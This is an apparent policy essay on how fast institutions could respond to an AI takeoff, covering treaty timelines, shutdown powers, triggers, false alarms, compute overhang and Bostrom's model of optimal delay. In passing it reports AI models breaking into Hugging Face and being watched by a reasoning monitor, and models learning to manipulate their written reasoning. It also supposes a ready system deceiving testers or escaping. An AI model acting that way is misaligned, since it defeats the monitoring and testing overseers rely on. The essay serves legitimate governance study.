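In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in that time. He worried that even the policymakers who had begun to act were at least a year behind the technology.

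The history of earlier agreements supports the comparison. The table shows how far each process had come one year and ten years after the first formal proposal or talks.

| Agreement | Started | In force | Time taken | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | 12 years | Debate at the UN | Signed, but not in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1997 | 29 years | Early talks | No working group to draft it |
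| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | 1989 | 6 years | Talks continuing | In force |
| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years | Debate in the EU's institutions | Not yet reached |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | No date | Over 13 years | First expert meeting | Still talking |

None of these efforts would have produced a binding rule within a one-month or one-year takeoff, even if governments had started on the first day. A ten-year takeoff would have been long enough for the Montreal Protocol and the AI Act. The autonomous weapons talks are the least encouraging case. Governments agreed only in November 2026 to start drawing up rules and left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

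Each comparison is misleading for a different reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with an Irish proposal at the UN, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not submit drafts until 1965, so the serious bargaining took about three years. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. However, only a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they expected to sell substitutes. The autonomous weapons talks required consensus among states whose armies wanted the weapons, so the 13 years of talks reflect those states' unwillingness to agree more than the speed of diplomacy.

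The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better guide to a treaty on superintelligence. Much of the delay in negotiating it came from a dispute over inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted until 1987, and an AI treaty would probably face the same dispute. Strategic arms talks were also slow. The START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

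The EU AI Act is the fastest of the five, but it covers only one jurisdiction. The European Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, but the Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

The table also makes institutions look faster than they are, because a rule can take many years to have its full effect after it comes into force. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles only in 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. And the table leaves out treaties that stalled, such as the comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which governments signed in 1996 and which is still not in force.

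### Acting in an emergency

Governments can move much faster after a shock, but that may not make demanding agreements possible. A convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries was in force six months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. It was a modest agreement that only required governments to share information, as the US–China incident channel might, and did not restrict anyone's reactors.

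Officials can act even sooner if they already have the legal power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for when to use it. The episode is good evidence that governments can act quickly on AI, though it gives little reason to think they would act at the right moment.

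Haste also makes decisions worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century's technological and political history happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

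In a fast takeoff, technological change would speed up while people kept working at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. After Pfizer announced the trial results for its coronavirus vaccine in 2020, almost a month passed before the US drug regulator's advisers met to discuss the vaccine, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Under that rule, a one-month takeoff could be half over before a committee could meet.

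### What the pandemic showed

People expect three advantages from a slow takeoff: institutions can learn from weaker AI, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna argues that governments had all three in the pandemic and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but the new virus also spread through people without symptoms, so the old lessons did not fully apply. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the disease as no worse than flu.

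Krakovna concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. Critics reply that most governments took strong action against COVID-19 within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus whose cases were doubling every few days, but it would be quick in a takeoff lasting years. They add that developers can choose not to release a dangerous system, whereas no one can prevent every new virus. Others think the pandemic resembles a fast takeoff more than a slow one because the threat arrived so suddenly.

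Krakovna treated the response to the coronavirus in 2020 as evidence about a takeoff lasting months, and the preparations in earlier years as evidence about a slow one. On this reading, the lack of preparation is the more worrying failure, because experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years and stockpiling masks was cheap. Takeoff would be a less familiar danger, and most precautions against it cost more than masks.

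Parts of the pandemic response were also encouraging. Regulators authorized a vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Krakovna later noted that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Institutions may therefore improve with practice, at least against threats like those they have faced before. Practice would help most if the early AI accidents were small and resembled the later, dangerous ones.

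### Triggers

Amodei gives a good reason not to write every rule now. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy suggested that a fixed list of requirements would focus on the wrong things. Measures that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A company can revise its list much more easily than a legislature can. Amodei therefore supported disclosure laws first, and binding rules only once the dangers were clearer. With a trigger, lawmakers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what will happen and making the timing depend on later events.

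MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They worry that otherwise each advance will look too modest to justify action. They also argue against waiting for certainty, because by then it will be too late to prepare.

There may be little time left to agree on such a trigger. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads reached 26% in August 2026. If that share kept rising at the pace of the previous six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027. Leading a task under supervision falls short of replacing a researcher, so the proposed trigger would probably be reached later. It would also be hard to apply, since a company that faced a pause at 50% would have a strong reason to report a figure just below that.

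MacAskill's more detailed plan for what should follow is a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. The plan dates from January 2026, according to *Articles by William MacAskill* from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A panel of experts would decide when the threshold had been crossed, guided by technical benchmarks, investment and economic statistics. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month at that point. During that month, delegates from every country that also verifiably paused would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and other subjects.

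The plan turns a gradual process into a single event that politicians and the public can prepare for. It also schedules the pause for when the evidence would be clearer and AI could help draft the treaties. But a month is very short. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks, after almost five years of talks. Delegates could perhaps do the same for several AI treaties if they arrived with nearly complete drafts.

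MacAskill concedes that the convention would help mainly in a medium-speed takeoff. In a very fast one, the decisive advances might come before delegates had arrived, unless the pause began automatically at the threshold. Caleb Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, likewise thinks a pause is more likely to work if it has clear triggers and takeoff is slow enough for people to enact it. The convention also faces a political difficulty, since governments that doubt an explosion will happen may find it pointless, or may promise a great deal because they never expect to have to deliver.

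### Standing powers to stop a model

A trigger is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. In June Amodei proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed its tests. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop training runs too. Members of Congress have proposed similar powers. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combines a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

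OpenAI's June proposals gave outside evaluators less authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a deployment under the scheme, and that policymakers have yet to build most of what the scheme needs, including the institutions that would do the assessing.

It is difficult to define when officials may block an AI model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, a court could block a model only if it presented an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. This test would suit a model that was helping someone attack a power grid, but it suits recursive self-improvement badly, because a system that was quickly building its successors might not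 be about to injure anyone. By the time a judge could see an imminent threat, the system might be too capable to stop. A trigger based on how much research AI does would let officials act earlier, but it would also let them halt work that had not yet endangered anybody.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would decide on a shutdown, what they would shut off and what would justify it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that three proposals for emergency shutdowns were before California and Congress as of 23 November, and that none was law. It adds that an untested shutdown procedure may fail. An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposes compulsory kill switches because attackers might use them. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted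 in the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages.

Officials who have the power to act may not use it. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA, Amodei's chosen model, estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Under overwhelming pressure, the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, more than four months after the first warning.

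### Rules that tighten by default, and treaties written early

A rule can depend less on officials' courage if it makes restraint the default. OpenAI adopted such a rule after its models broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

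Most proposals for governments would let a model go ahead unless an agency acts. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants would end automatically unless an agency extended it. A stricter law could keep the wait in place until the agency had approved the model. That would protect the public if the agency was overwhelmed during a fast takeoff, but a slow or hostile agency could block harmless models by doing nothing.

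International agreements can use the same device to get around a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain that Iran was violating the deal, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany filed a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. An AI treaty with such a clause could impose tighter limits within weeks, as long as its members had agreed on those limits years earlier.

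People have already written treaty texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues. A finished text saves time on drafting but not on ratification. To ratify a formal treaty, for instance, a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Governments can shorten the wait by applying an agreement provisionally, as they did with GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

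Some agreements may also be possible only if countries negotiate them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the United States and China do not yet know which of them would control superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of everything, so both have a reason to promise to share. Once one of them had clearly won, it would no longer have that reason, so an early promise is worth little unless the loser could still enforce it.

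### AI tools for officials

If AI makes researchers faster, it could also help the people who oversee them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using AI to make forecasts, advise on policy and check arguments in real time. In 2025 they found that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change their procurement rules and train staff now, which would cost little even if no intelligence explosion came.

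AI would speed up some parts of government much more than others. Suppose an emergency law takes twelve weeks, with four spent on research and drafting and eight on hearings, bargaining and votes. An AI system that did the research and drafting instantly would save only a third of the time. AI could speed up monitoring more, because software can watch thousands of AI agents at once and stop them without a vote. But officials would have to trust the system that advised them or did the monitoring, and if a frontier developer supplied it, they would be relying on the company they were supposed to oversee.

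### False alarms and missed warnings

Every trigger will sometimes fire unnecessarily and sometimes fail to fire when it should. Suppose that missing a real danger would do a thousand times as much harm as stopping development unnecessarily. A regulator should then order a stop whenever the danger is more than about 0.1% likely. Yet of every 1,000 stops ordered at that level of risk, about 999 would be unnecessary. A regulator that did its job perfectly would look foolish almost every time, and legislators might abolish its power to order stops before anyone needed it.

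One company could pause for half an hour every week without losing much. A month's pause across the United States would use up about a seventh of the country's average lead over China if Chinese developers kept working, so two or three false alarms could end political support for the system. A sensible design would therefore begin with a short, narrow stop and require stronger evidence for each extension.

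Using several triggers can also help. Suppose a government watches five independent indicators, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year and a 70% chance of detecting a real takeoff.

| Rule for acting | False alarm in a given year | Detects a real takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least two indicators | 8% | 97% |
| At least three indicators | 1% | 84% |

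Requiring two indicators removes most of the false alarms with little downside. Real indicators would be less independent than this assumes, and a takeoff driven by software alone could happen without triggering any indicator that depends on chips or electricity. Waiting for a second indicator also takes time, which might not matter in a takeoff lasting a year but could be fatal in one lasting a month.

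### What each speed allows

| Length of takeoff | What institutions can do during it | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Companies and agencies can halt training runs and shut down models. Leaders can warn each other. Nobody can pass an ordinary law or negotiate a treaty from the start. | Triggers that act automatically, powers to stop training, rehearsed shutdowns, strong security, evaluators inside developers, and any international limits already in force |
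| One year | Legislatures can pass emergency laws. Governments can hold a short pause, finish treaties that are nearly complete and apply them provisionally. | Reliable measures of AI's share of research, standing powers, draft treaties, an inventory of chips, and trained inspectors |
| Ten years | Legislatures can pass ordinary laws and correct them after failures. Governments might negotiate a new treaty if they want one as much as they wanted the Montreal Protocol. | Incident reporting, access for outside evaluators, laws that are easy to amend, and enough emergency power to stop a single early catastrophe |

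## Whether slowing down leads to a faster jump later

Limits on training would give slow institutions more time, but they might also make the eventual takeoff faster. If developers are barred from training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, unused capacity builds up, which AI researchers call an overhang. When the limits end, developers could use all of this capacity at once and make what would otherwise be years of progress in months.

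OpenAI's pretraining may be a small example of a delay leading to a faster jump, if gw is right that loss fell so quickly in 2026 because a backlog of delayed research arrived at once. However, nobody imposed that delay.

### The case for starting early

The argument became prominent through OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company wanted a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) so that people could adapt and governments could regulate while the stakes were fairly low. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected that starting early would leave less of a compute overhang and make coordination easier.

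*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post by two outsiders, reconstructs the reasoning in more detail. They concede that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about the risks. A later group might be larger and less careful and have far more chips.

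The post also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to what they have seen. It could therefore make sense to start takeoff sooner if that makes it last longer. A leading developer might even want to use all the available capacity, so that none is left to cause a sudden jump.

One commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when takeoff starts, so a developer that follows this strategy gives up time now for a benefit that may never come. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's promises of later caution to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The argument about coordination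 has also weakened since 2023, because Chinese developers are now close behind.

### How OpenAI's position has changed

The 2023 statement supported some slowdowns. It said that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders thought the time to slow down was close. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety", and that no developer could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. Three days later, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI should put safety requirements ahead of capability growth if it could not have both. Neither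 repeated the claim that an early start makes takeoff slower. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI still believes in learning from gradual use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. Staff paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Limited internal use was enough to find these problems, so the episode supports proceeding in small steps more than starting early.

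Pachocki's main reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is now defence against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The strategy could still work if defenders got the better models first. But Pachocki also says there is a narrow window for using the best existing models to secure critical systems. A limit on new training would not interrupt that work, and if it also delayed attackers' models, defenders would have more time to finish it.

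### How large the jump would be

If available computing power grew fourfold a year, a two-year halt on larger training runs would let developers use 16 times as much when it ended. Growth is now slower. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, total installed computing power will soon grow at about the same rate, and developers could use about six times as much after a two-year halt.

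Other measures give larger steps. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is an 11-fold increase over two years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold over two years. Developers could increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows by using a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers still don't use much of the world's AI computing power, so a developer that rented more after a halt could exceed the sixfold step.

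The size of the step also depends on what else the halt covers and how it ends.

| Two-year halt on larger training runs | Step in available computing when it ends |
|---|---|
| Installed computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.3 times |
| Lower investment cuts growth to 1.5-fold a year | 2.3 times |
| Governments hold chip sales at their current level | 2.8 times |
| Chip production stops | None |
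| Growth stays at 2.5-fold, but the limit then doubles every three months | 2 times at each stage, for a year |

Holding sales steady still leaves a step of almost three, because at the current growth rate a year's sales add about 90% of the computing already installed. In the last row, the limit catches up with the supply of chips after four doublings. If the limit rose only 2.5-fold a year, it would never catch up and there would be no jump.

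Investment might not fall much if the halt covered only training, since companies also need chips to serve customers. Better algorithms could add more to the jump than chips do. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of research would multiply the sixfold step from chips by another 36. Pachocki observes that algorithmic progress tends to depend on access to computing, so a halt on large runs would probably slow that progress.

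In the simplest case, a developer could train the same model on the same date with or without the halt, because the chips it needs would become available at the same time. The halt would only remove the weaker models in between, so researchers would spend two years working on today's models instead of steadily better ones. In practice, the halt would probably cause some delay, because developers learn from each generation and use its revenue to buy chips. One commenter on the 2023 post guessed that algorithms matter about as much as hardware, and that a pause would therefore gain six months now and lose three later.

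### Slowing early or late

Amodei argues that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, whereas they can learn a great deal from current models. This is a strong argument about alignment research, but governments could have used an earlier pause to count chips, train inspectors and draft treaties, none of which requires a dangerous model.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China still insisted on racing, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks many years of slower development are necessary, far more than a brief pause at the last moment would provide.

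Another reason not to wait is technical. Pachocki reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check them, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it. Researchers may therefore learn more easily from today's models than from the last ones before superintelligence, although those later models would be more like the systems researchers most need to understand.

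Bostrom favours a late pause. He divides the time before launch into a period before AGI is technically ready and a possible pause afterwards. He expects safety work to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months of that pause and fairly rapidly for about another year, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help them. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases he would speed up development so that AGI is ready sooner and then pause, a policy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that people who thought an early pause had been pointless might refuse a later one that mattered more.

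Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress in his model, so the model can't show that it would happen. A system that was ready to launch might deceive its testers or escape, and its developer would be under great pressure to release it. Test results could be misleading even if the system didn't deceive its testers. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time.

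### The cost of delay

Bostrom wants to keep delays short mainly because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent medicine might save many of them. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and that successfully launching superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

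Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety work reduces the danger quickly enough. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe at the start and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

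| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves quickly, developers don't have to wait long.

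The model exaggerates the harm from short delays. A constant death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year among 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are not yet old, so relatively few of them will die in the next few years. At a death rate of 1%, which is still above the real one, the eight-month delay in the table becomes almost nine years. This exaggeration matters less in Bostrom's fuller models, which also discount benefits that come later.

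A simpler calculation uses the actual number of deaths, about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the people now alive. If superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The real threshold would be lower, because superintelligence could not cure everyone on its first day. Many of the medical benefits might also come from AI that falls well short of superintelligence, and a limit on frontier training would not necessarily stop companies from using such systems.

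All these figures cover only people who already exist. Including future generations makes extinction far worse, so it can justify a much longer delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom said in a discussion of his own paper that he would not endorse its narrower perspective all things considered. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

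Delay would also hurt people who are old, ill or poor the most, because they have the most to gain from an early success and the least time to wait for it. But a catastrophe would kill them too, so their situation strengthens the case for keeping a delay short only if extending it would add little safety.

### Which limits create an overhang

The overhang argument is strongest against a long halt that freezes the size of training runs without limiting chip production or research, and then ends all at once. At current growth rates, each extra year of the halt multiplies the size of the eventual jump by 2.5.

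Short delays create very little overhang. A 90-day wait of the kind Amodei wants written into law would leave developers with about 25% more computing power than they had at the start, and Anthropic's six-week delay about 11% more. Even a seven-month pause, as long as the average American lead over China, would less than double their computing power.

Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of computing used for capabilities research at 15%, compared with 66% in their example of a company that is not slowing down. Lifting the cap all at once would make the computing for this research jump by a factor of 4.4, whether the cap had lasted one year or five. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect that to be enough, so they want governments to use the year to put a more durable system in place.

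The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November would avoid a sudden jump if the steps between them were small, because developers would soon reach the next limit after passing one. Chips could accumulate for years without causing a jump as long as everyone complied, but a larger unused stock would let a developer or government that broke the rules advance faster. Long-lasting limits on training therefore also need controls on chips. The MIRI draft leaves this risk in place because it lets countries keep their chips, although its plan to resume development in a single monitored project would avoid a race when the limits ended as planned.
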